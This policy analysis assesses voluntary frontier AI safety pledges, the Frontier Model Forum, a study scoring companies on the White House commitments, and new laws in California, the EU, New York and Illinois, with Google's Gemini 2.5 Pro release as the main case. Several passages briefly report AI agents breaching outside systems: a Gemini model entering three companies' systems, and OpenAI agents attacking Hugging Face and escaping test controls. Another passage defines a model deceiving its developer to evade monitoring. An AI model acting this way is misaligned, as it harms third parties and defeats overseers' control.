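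Google announced the Forum with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI on 26 July 2023. Five days earlier, in White House commitment 2, all four had promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for shared safety standards. Five days is too short to design an industry body, so the companies were almost certainly planning the Forum while they negotiated the commitments. Commitment 2 may therefore have included something they already intended to do.

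### Aims and membership

The founders reused some of the White House's wording in their joint announcement, which Anthropic (2023) published. Their four aims were to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with governments and others, and support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now lists three mandates, on best practices, science and sharing information, and no longer includes the social uses of AI. The Forum concentrates on severe dangers such as biological weapons and advanced hacking.

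The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three requirements for joining. A company must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale. It must have a record on safety, including public guidelines for assessing risks and internal reviews that can delay or stop a release. It must also promise to take part and to help fund the Forum for at least three years.

The Forum has loosened its definition of a frontier model. In 2023 a model had to exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Now it has to outperform every model that has been in wide use for 12 months or more, so a company almost a year behind the leaders can qualify. Even so, the Forum has grown little. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened. The Forum still had six members, all American, when its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified before a committee of the US Congress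 in June 2026 (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole, 2026).

### What the Forum has produced

Most of the Frontier Model Forum's output is guidance. Its *Publications* page lists 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports up to the end of July 2026. The reports explain how to test models for dangerous abilities, set risk thresholds, choose safeguards, use outside assessors and manage hacking risks.

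Google helped to fund and oversee the Forum's advice on safety testing, but the advice made no visible difference to the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 18 March 2025, the Forum published a brief on which results of biological safety tests a company should make public, share only with trusted experts, or keep private. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes the brief as preliminary thinking across the member companies. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro one week after the brief appeared, without publishing any safety test results. The Forum's report on outside assessments came out on 4 August, but Google did not name the model's outside testers until 29 August, in answer to TIME.

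The Forum also funds research through the AI Safety Fund, which its four founders and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023 with about $12 million. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that test whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. Safety teams, regulators and academics can all use it.

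The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum, which the AI companies pay for and govern, then took over. It now manages grants meant to support independent evaluation of those companies' models. The grant-making is therefore less separate from the companies, though that doesn't make the research unreliable.

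The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. UK AISI's reported budget is more than 20 times as large.

#### The agreement on sharing information

In March 2025, 20 months after the White House commitments, the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about risks with one another. It covers three subjects:

- weaknesses in models, such as ways of getting around their safeguards;
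- threats, meaning attempts to steal or tamper with a model;
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with weapons, hacking, or acting without human direction.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared information about security flaws, collections of successful attacks on safeguards, and improved safety procedures, according to the Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. The Forum says this helped members make their models safer, and it planned to try sharing with AI companies outside the Forum. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how much each company contributed or what it changed as a result.

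This kind of sharing is probably the strongest argument for the Forum. A company that discovers a new attack on its own safeguards has good reason to keep it from the public, and competitors need a way to warn each other without breaching competition law. But the agreement does not increase public disclosure. Google could have told the other members about the Gemini test incident of May 2026 through this channel without the public learning of it. In a brief that same month, the Forum similarly distinguished its own information sharing from incident reporting, in which companies notify regulators within a set period.

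### Whether the Forum can audit or punish a member

The Forum's published accounts of its mission, membership and finances do not mention any power to inspect a member's safety tests, or to fine or expel a member. Companies must meet the membership criteria to join, but the Forum does not say whether it later checks that they still meet them. Members fund the Forum through fees and oversee it through their representatives. Google's representative in the 2025 annual report was Owen Larter, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs, so any decision to discipline Google would involve him and representatives of five competitors.

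In 2023, the founders also promised to set up an advisory board with people from "a diversity of backgrounds". The annual report lists only the six company representatives, and the Forum's description of its governance mentions no advisory board.

In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a new AI standards body. OpenAI said the companies were working on it together, and it was modelled on an American regulator of brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). That regulator, FINRA, is a private organisation that can fine its members or bar them from the business. The companies had at first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), but The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety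 Group Takes Shape* reported that they now meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. The plan suggests that three of the Forum's four founders saw a need for something the Forum did not provide. It is too early to tell whether the new body would have FINRA's powers as well as its structure.

### Whether the Forum is a lobby

The Forum says it "does not engage in lobbying", but on the day the companies announced it, Fortune described it as possibly the first true AI lobby (Confino, 2023).

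Much of the disagreement is about what "lobbying" means. Mark Fagan, who lectures on lobbying at Harvard, told Confino that any attempt by an organisation to influence policy can count. The Forum lobbies by that standard, since it sent five comments to the US government between September 2024 and March 2026, including one on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

The Forum seems to define lobbying more narrowly. Meserole told Congress that he would not argue for "specific policy measures", citing the Forum's policy against lobbying. Later in the same testimony, he advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information about AI risks instead of creating new ones, and to clarify how competition law applies to them. The Forum runs one of those channels. His testimony therefore included policy advice from a body with an interest in the outcome, though it did not campaign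 for or against a particular bill.

Fortune's label is only loosely accurate, since most of the Forum's publications are technical. The companies can also lobby under their own names, so the Forum's restraint is weak evidence of what they want from governments.

### A score for each promise

The most thorough test of whether companies kept their White House promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang of Brown University and three co-authors. They used the White House's own words to divide the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies, which produced 480 scores.

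A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers collected these documents by hand and with an AI search tool, up to 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored every item. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76%, and the whole group discussed and settled the rest. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

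A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise in private. Only commitment 6 required companies to publish anything. Some high scores are also easier to earn than they look. Anthropic, for instance, received all four points for watermarking because it did not make pictures or recordings.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Apple made the commitments a year after the first group, so it had less time to act on them.

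Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% in their summary but 23% in their full results, because they give Palantir a score of zero in one place and full marks in another. The overall average rounds to 53% either way. A low score on security is less damning than one on reporting, because a company has good reason not to publish how it guards its models.

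On public reporting, all 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five, including Google, published safety evaluations that satisfied the researchers. Every company had promised both in the same commitment. Describing a model's capabilities also advertises it, while publishing safety evaluations might put customers off. If the pledge had been the main influence on the companies' behaviour, the two numbers should have been closer.

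MIT Technology Review had earlier found a similar pattern. For the first anniversary of the commitments, it asked the original seven companies what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less progress on sharing information and reporting to the public.

### Google's scores

Google earned 23 of the 30 points. The table shows how they were spread across the commitments.

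| Commitment | Google | Average of 16 companies | Where Google lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 67% | 35% | Testing for every kind of risk on the White House's list |
| 2. Sharing information | 75% | 53% | Sharing with governments |
| 3. Protecting model weights | 33% | 23% | Secure storage; a programme to detect insider threats |
| 4. Reports of flaws by outsiders | 50% | 34% | New bounties, contests or prizes |
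| 5. Watermarking | 100% | 92% | None |
| 6. Public reporting | 86% | 64% | Results of adversarial testing |
| 7. Research on harms to society | 100% | 55% | None |
| 8. Help with large problems | 67% | 35% | Helping citizens to understand AI |
| All 30 indicators | 77% | 53% | |

Google scored above the average on every commitment. Its third place overall depends partly on the weighting, since a commitment with seven indicators counts for more than a commitment with two. If each commitment counted equally, Google would score 72% and drop to fourth, behind Microsoft.

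Two of the missing points relate to the later dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had not published the results of adversarial testing by the end of 2024, and it also left the results of human red-teaming out of the new model's first card. The other missing point, for sharing information with governments, is harder to judge. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned it, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Google had let the UK government's AISI test earlier Gemini models, so its zero may reflect a lack of published information more than a lack of sharing.

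The scores do not show whether the lawmakers' accusation is correct, because the researchers stopped collecting evidence 12 weeks before Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 86% for public reporting describes Google's conduct with earlier models. A later cutoff would not have helped much, because the indicators do not measure when a company publishes its documents. Researchers working in July 2025 could have given Google points for documents that did not exist when Google released the model to the public.

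### Why Forum members score higher

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. They averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The study can't show that joining the Forum makes companies behave better.

Part of the gap is circular, because the researchers relied largely on Forum membership when they awarded points for sharing information with other companies and for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. All six members got both points, although they did not sign their information-sharing agreement until March 2025, three months after the cutoff. They may have shared information informally before then, but the researchers based the points mostly on the Forum's purpose.

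Without the two indicators, the members would average about 73% and the rest about 42%, so the gap would shrink by only three percentage points.

The membership rules probably explain more. A company can't join until it has published guidelines on risk and shown that it reviews its models for safety. The study awards points for these kinds of documents, so the Forum selects companies that would score well anyway. Its members are also leading developers of frontier models, and the White House wrote its commitments for such developers. A company such as Salesforce or Palantir, whose main business is software for other organisations, has less to report about models of its own.

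The order in which companies made the commitments raises the same problem. The first seven averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that followed in September 2023. Six of the first seven are the Forum's members, and the seventh, Inflection, scored 37%. With only one early signer outside the Forum, the study can't separate the effect of signing early from that of joining the Forum, or either from the effect of being a large AI developer.

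Researchers would need scores from both before and after July 2023 to find out whether the pledges or the Forum changed anything, but Wang and colleagues measured the companies only once. They recommend that companies report on their progress six months after making such commitments and identify which actions they would not have taken otherwise. Google could still publish such a report, which would be better evidence than any comparison with Apple or Palantir.

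### Seoul signatories without a safety framework

In the Seoul commitments, each organisation agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the February 2025 summit in France. This promise is much easier to check, because it only requires finding out whether the framework was published.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had failed to publish a framework, including all three Chinese companies, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. MiniMax and 01.ai had joined only days before the summit and could hardly have met the deadline, but Zhipu.ai had almost nine months. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025.

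Google published its safety framework before the Seoul summit opened, so it is a poor example of the pledge's influence. Anthropic had published the first such framework in September 2023. The pledge could only have led to new frameworks at companies that had none in May 2024, and some of them probably did write one because they had promised to. By the end of 2025, however, California had passed a law requiring large developers to publish such frameworks, and the EU had asked for them in a code, so these measures may have influenced the later frameworks as much as the pledge did.

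The count also treats all frameworks alike, however strict their terms, and a company can weaken its framework after publishing it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause the development of a model if its safety measures were inadequate. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company cited collective action problems, meaning that a company gains little by pausing alone while its competitors continue. Anthropic dropped the commitment even though it was a founding member of the Forum and had the second-highest score in the White House study.

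## The same duties once written into law

On 29 September 2025, a month after the British lawmakers' letter, California enacted a law that sets the deadline missing from the White House and Seoul commitments. The bill, SB 53, dates from that January, so the letter didn't prompt it, but the legislature had noticed a similar problem. In the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature credits the main developers with making safety frameworks a voluntary industry practice, but objects that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The EU, New York and Illinois have also passed laws with similar duties.

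### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It applies to companies that train a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. This definition avoids the argument over whether a model is "overall" ahead of its rivals, although outsiders often don't know how many operations a company used.

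Stricter duties apply to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Google is far above that threshold. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a parent company can't escape these duties by keeping its laboratory in a separate firm.

The main duty concerns new frontier models and older ones that the company has changed substantially. The company must publish a transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with" their deployment. Every developer must give basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise:

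- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own safety framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- anything else it did to follow the framework for that model.

A model card can contain all of this. But "catastrophic" here refers only to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and involves weapons, crimes committed by a model without human oversight, or loss of control. The content-policy scores that made up most of the safety figures in Google's April 2025 card would not count towards the requirement.

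A company may redact its report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments has a comparable exception but does not require companies to explain what they leave out.

SB 53 also makes a company's own framework enforceable. A large developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, the same maximum as for publishing no report, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. But the company still writes the framework, and one with few firm promises is hard to break. The company can also change the terms if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

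### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which include those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. GPT-4 had probably passed the EU threshold, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*.

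The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out the Act's mandatory duties in more detail. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that sign, as Google did, can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the work on its safety chapter. Bengio is one of the two researchers whose estimates of extinction risk the British lawmakers cited.

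Under the code, a company must submit a Safety and Security Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office before it places a model on the market. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the report describes the model, its risks and the measures taken against them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies must also go through the risk process before a significant update. It considers the chapter's minimum standard far stricter than industry practice at the time.

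This report goes to a regulator, so a company can meet the deadline without the public seeing any safety results on release day. This is almost the reverse of California's approach. The EU's maximum fine is also much higher. Article 101 of the Act sets it at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For Google, 3% would be billions of dollars.

### New York and Illinois

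New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that it covers developers that make frontier models available in New York, but not companies that only build products on other developers' models. Its computing threshold is the same as California's.

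The amendment brought the law closer to California's in other ways. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment adopted the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The timing rule, quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, repeats California's phrase "before, or concurrently with". But New York adds a specialist office within its Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules and, according to Davis Polk, enforce some provisions itself.

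Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its main addition, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, is that large developers must pay an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Companies must also publish information about the audit results, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Unlike the outside testing in the Google dispute, an audit checks whether the company followed the rules and need not test the model for dangerous abilities.

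Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard because developers offer their frontier models nationwide.

A dash in the table marks a point that remains unconfirmed.

| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and code | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | August 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
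| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Frontier models; threshold — |
| Safety report due | By release | Before the model goes on the EU market | By release | Before release |
| Main reader | The public | The AI Office | The public | The public |
| Outside testers | Extent of their role, without names | No public statement due at release | — | Annual audit; duty to describe testers — |
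| Enforcement | Attorney General | European Commission | Attorney General and a state office | — |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million, then $3 million | — |

### The release of 25 March 2025 under each law

None of these duties applied when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is unclear whether the American laws would have covered the model, because Google has not published how much computing power it used to train it. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out two years after GPT-4, so it almost certainly exceeded the EU's threshold. It may also have exceeded the American one, which is ten times higher, and the comparison below assumes it did.

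#### Under California's law

Google would have broken SB 53 on the first day by publishing no report. It would still have been in violation after publishing the model card on 16 April, which listed its Frontier Safety Framework tests but gave no results and didn't mention outside testers. The law requires a summary of both. Google supplied the results on 28 April.

SB 53 requires a company to describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but not to name them. Google said nothing about outside testers until 28 April, which would have been unlawful. It then mentioned "third party external testers" only in passing, which might not have met the requirement. Its June technical report came closer, with a section on external testing. Google could still have kept the names private indefinitely, so the lawmakers' demand for names and dates goes beyond both SB 53 and the Seoul text.

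Google might have faced a second charge over the next version of the model, which it dated 6 May but did not add to the card until 9 May. The update would have been three days late if the changes to the model were "substantial". The law leaves much of that judgement to the company, which must explain in its framework how it decides.

#### Whether calling the model experimental would have helped

The letter's first demand was for a definition of deployment, which SB 53 provides. Under the law, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", even if access is free or the product is unfinished. The only exception is access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

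Google could have made only a weak argument for this exception. Tulsee Doshi said experimental releases were meant to collect feedback, which sounds like evaluation. But the word "primary" undercuts that argument, because most of the hundreds of millions of people who could use the model were just using a chatbot. An outside tester such as Apollo Research would fit the exception much better.

Gemini 4 Argon is a harder case, and SB 53 was in force when Google released it. Vetted cybersecurity experts had the model 13 days before the date on its model card. If their main task was to evaluate Argon, the gap was lawful. Google's plan to use their feedback before a wider release supports that reading, but it would be weaker if any of them mainly used Argon for their ordinary work.

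#### Under the other three laws

In the EU, whether Google breached its reporting duty would have depended on what it had sent to the AI Office. If it had submitted a full Model Report before offering Gemini 2.5 Pro in Europe, it could have made the public wait 22 or 34 days without breaching that duty. If it had submitted nothing, it would have been late from the first day. The experimental label would not have exempted the model, because under the Act a free model still counts as placed on the market if it is supplied in the course of business. Keeping the testers' names from the public would not have breached the reporting duty.

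New York's law has the same timing rule as California's, so it would probably have produced the same result for both delays. A late report on the May version could have counted as a second violation, raising the maximum penalty from $1 million to $3 million. How the law would treat the experimental label and the unnamed testers depends on how closely its definitions and list of report contents follow California's. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as borrowing many of its core duties from both states, so a release without a report would have been a violation there too, with the same uncertainty about the label and the testers.

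The Illinois audit could have helped establish whether Google had finished its tests for dangerous abilities by 25 March, which the voluntary pledges left unclear. An auditor checking Google's compliance with its own framework would have had reason to ask when the tests took place. Any answer would have come from someone outside the company, though it might have come a year late.

#### How much the penalties would matter

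California's maximum penalty is small for the companies it applies to. SB 53 caps it at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the lowest revenue that makes a developer "large", and Google earns far more than that minimum. The law has no daily rate, so a late report might cost a company $1 million whether it arrived after three days or three months. A company in a hurry to beat a competitor could accept the fine as a business expense.

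The penalty may still deter a company that would find a court case more embarrassing than a letter from lawmakers. The law also removes the excuse that nobody had agreed on a date. It does less to improve the content of reports, since a large developer only has to publish "summaries". The brief account of dangerous abilities in Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, published after SB 53 took effect, could satisfy that requirement while leaving out the details critics wanted.

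### Incidents that the laws keep private

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This requirement probably would not have revealed the Gemini incident of May 2026. Most of the definition concerns deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported such harm from the Gemini model's entry into three companies' systems. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception greatly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

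Even a report that Google had to file would have been confidential, because the law exempts these reports from California's public records rules. Starting in 2027, the public will get an annual summary without company names. The EU's deadlines are shorter. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to BCLP's *The EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Gemini incident might have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, but Google would have reported it to the AI Office, not the public.

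### The United Kingdom

The UK government has not introduced a frontier AI bill. If Google repeated the March 2025 release today, no British law would require it to publish a safety report, name its testers or give the model to UK AISI. The 36 signatories who sit at Westminster could vote for such a law, but they would need the support of many colleagues and probably of the government.

British users also benefit from California's law, because anyone can read a report that a company must publish on its website. The EU's approach helps them less, because the AI Office answers to the European Commission and the UK has left the EU. The British government therefore depends on California for the disclosure its lawmakers asked for, and the state could weaken its law without consulting the UK.

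### Consumer law and public promises

American law offers another way to enforce a pledge. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive acts" by companies, and the states have similar laws. A company is free to promise nothing about safety, but if it falsely tells the public that it tests its models in a certain way, it may have deceived its customers. This applies even if the original pledge was voluntary, because the offence is the misleading statement.

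The FTC generally considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. This test would be hard to apply to Google's pledges. Google made the White House and Seoul commitments to governments, and few people choose a chatbot because of them. The commitments also set no date for a report, so a regulator could hardly prove that Google's August 2025 claim to be fulfilling its public commitments was false.

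Google's statements about its own conduct are easier to check. It said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, and said in the April model card that this included the tests for dangerous abilities. If documents showed that Google had not run those tests by 25 March, a regulator would have a specific false statement, but would still have to show that it mattered to consumers.

SB 53 makes such a case simpler in California. It bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks, and the text doesn't require proof that any customer relied on the statement. A company can defend itself by showing that it spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds. The ban would cover a false claim about the Seoul commitments only if the claim also concerned catastrophic risk or the company's framework.

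#### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers possible deception and harm to consumers, and that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties. In October the agency subpoenaed both companies for documents on security incidents and safeguards. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, it also sought some of their marketing materials, which would let it compare what they told customers with what they did.

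Neither report names Google as a target, although Engadget expected the FTC to send demands to other AI companies later. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, wrote on 1 October that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation or what action might follow.

#### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

State governments have moved faster. On 14 October 2026 eight of them filed separate lawsuits accusing OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). The states want civil penalties and court orders barring misleading safety claims. Most of the allegations concern children and vulnerable users, so the cases are only a partial guide to how a court would treat promises about testing frontier models.

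California's lawsuit of 16 November is much closer to the Google dispute. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its models' July attack on Hugging Face. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he alleges OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping.

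Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could cost the company far more than $1 million. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

The press accounts describe claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, but none mentions SB 53. This is possibly because SB 53 mainly covers reports, frameworks and a narrow class of incidents, while Bonta's complaint is about how OpenAI ran its tests. The Unfair Competition Law, which is older, also lets him rely on a wider range of public statements.

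No company is known to have been penalized under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect yet. No regulator is known to have brought a case against Google over its safety reports or public pledges.

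## Whether the pledges take the place of regulation in Google's policy

California, New York, Illinois and the EU have all written parts of Google's pledges into law. At any point after July 2023, Google could have asked lawmakers to make the same duties binding on itself and its competitors. It could also have used its pledges as an argument against new laws, or treated the pledges and legislation as separate subjects.

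There is a reasonable case for each of three views of how pledges like Google's relate to regulation. Critics suspect that the pledges are a substitute for it, either reducing the pressure for a law or replacing the company's own support for one. The White House described its commitments as a temporary bridge to binding rules. A company can also treat its pledges as a complement to regulation that it supports.

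### The pledges as a substitute

The economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) described in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* how a voluntary promise can prevent a law. People who want a law must organise and lobby for it, which is only worthwhile if the law would improve on what they already have by enough to justify the effort. A company that voluntarily gives them part of what they want makes that improvement smaller, perhaps small enough that they give up.

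In a hypothetical example, a law on AI safety reports is worth 8 to a group of campaigners, and lobbying for it costs them 3 and always succeeds. They lobby because their net gain is 5. The company then makes a pledge that would be worth 6 to them if kept. The law would now add only 2, less than the cost of lobbying, so they stop. But if they think there is only an even chance that the company will keep its word, the pledge is worth 3 to them, the law would add 5, and they lobby again.

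| Situation | Value of the pledge | What the law would add | Cost of lobbying | Do they lobby? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 0 | 8 | 3 | Yes |
| A pledge they trust | 6 | 2 | 3 | No |
| The same pledge, believed half the time | 3 | 5 | 3 | Yes |

More generally, let L be the value of the law, C the cost of lobbying, P the value of the pledge if the company keeps it, and q the probability that it will. The campaigners lobby when L − qP is greater than C. In the example, they lobby when qP is less than 5, so a pledge worth 6 stops them only if they are at least 83% confident that the company will keep it. The company can therefore promise less than the law would require, but only if the campaigners trust it enough to keep its pledge.

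The campaigners can be better off with a pledge. In the example, a trusted pledge gives them 6, while the law would have given them 5 after the cost of lobbying. They lose out if the company does less than it promised and they don't notice, or notice only after their campaign has broken up and would be expensive to restart.

Some evidence supports both halves of this argument. Maxwell and colleagues found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation grew, which they measured by the membership of conservation groups. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. The White House and Seoul commitments come fairly close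 to that condition, since most leading developers agreed to at least one of them, though DeepSeek agreed to neither.

Companies can have other reasons to regulate themselves. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon discusses the possibility that pollution is a sign of inefficient production, so that a company saves money by cutting it. Google similarly has a commercial reason to test its models, because a chatbot that gives dangerous advice is bad for business. It has less commercial reason to publish the results.

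Because no one monitors the 2023 commitments, it is also hard to judge whether to trust companies to keep them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* warns that a public promise can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. In the economists' terms, the public may be too confident that a company will keep its pledge, because the evidence is inside the company.

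#### What PauseAI was trying to do

PauseAI's campaign fits this model well. The group wanted to hold Google accountable partly to preserve the legitimacy of the AI safety summits and partly "to facilitate the passage of future AI regulation". Publicising what it saw as a broken promise gave people a reason to trust the pledges less and to see more value in a law. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told TIME that voluntary commitments were "just not working" and that it was time for "real regulation".

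The lawmakers' strategy could weaken the case for a law. Their letter asked Google to be more open about its reports and testers. If Google did everything they asked, its pledges would become more valuable and a law would add less. Google has published model cards faster since August 2025, which may already have had some of this effect, whatever its reasons.

If the pledges reduced the pressure for laws, they didn't reduce it enough to stop California, New York, Illinois or the EU from passing them. The pledges may have delayed those laws or made them milder, but nobody can observe what the legislatures would have done otherwise. Google's own requests to lawmakers are easier to check.

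### The pledges as a bridge

The best evidence for the bridge view is the text of the 2023 commitments. The White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that managing the risks of AI would require new laws, oversight and enforcement. This passage is in the introduction, where the administration described its own plans. But the section on the companies' promises also describes the commitments as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime", so Google knew when it joined that the government meant to build on them.

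Many supporters of the commitments saw them as a step toward regulation. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, a CNAS commentary by Scharre, Depp and Fist (2023), Scharre called the promises a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. Depp noted that the administration had so far relied mostly on non-binding statements, and that going further would require Congress to act.

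As a bridge to regulation, voluntary pledges let companies start testing and reporting immediately, while a legislature may take years to pass a law. Wang and colleagues, who scored companies on the White House commitments, add that voluntary measures let companies try out different methods and follow a similar approach in countries with different legal systems. Lawmakers can then copy the methods that worked.

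Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of California's SB 53, described his bill in roughly this way. His office wrote that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntary commitments on testing and safety protocols, and that SB 53 "codifies" them to create a level playing field. A company that keeps its promises has a good reason to welcome such a law, because careful testing and reporting take time and money, and a competitor that skips them can release its model sooner.

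#### How long the commitments last

In a duration clause, the companies say they intend the commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". On the bridge view, this means the pledges expire as law replaces them.

The clause does not specify whose regulations count. SB 53 is a state law, but the companies made their commitments to the federal government. It is also unclear whether each commitment expires separately. If it does, Google could argue that SB 53 has replaced part of commitment 6, on public reporting. But SB 53 requires reports on catastrophic risks, while commitment 6 also covers bias and other effects on society, so users would get less information. If the commitments expire only as a group, all eight probably still apply, since no American law covers the whole list. Google is not known to have claimed that any of them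 has lapsed.

More importantly for Google's policy, the clause contains no promise to support a law. A company could keep all eight commitments and lobby against every bill that would make them binding. Under the clause, the pledges would then stay in effect for as long as the lobbying succeeded. The wording is good evidence of what the White House wanted and what the companies knew, but weak evidence of what Google would do when a bill appeared.

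### The pledges as a complement

Google described the regulation it wants in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), which it filed on 13 March 2025, 12 days before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Trump administration had asked for ideas for a national AI plan, and Google replied that the country needed "the right policy frameworks" to benefit from AI.

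Axios (2025) summarises Google's main requests: government investment in AI, balanced export controls, partnerships with national laboratories, and federal policy that would pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. For AI applications, Google wanted a risk-based approach built on existing regulations instead of a new set of laws.

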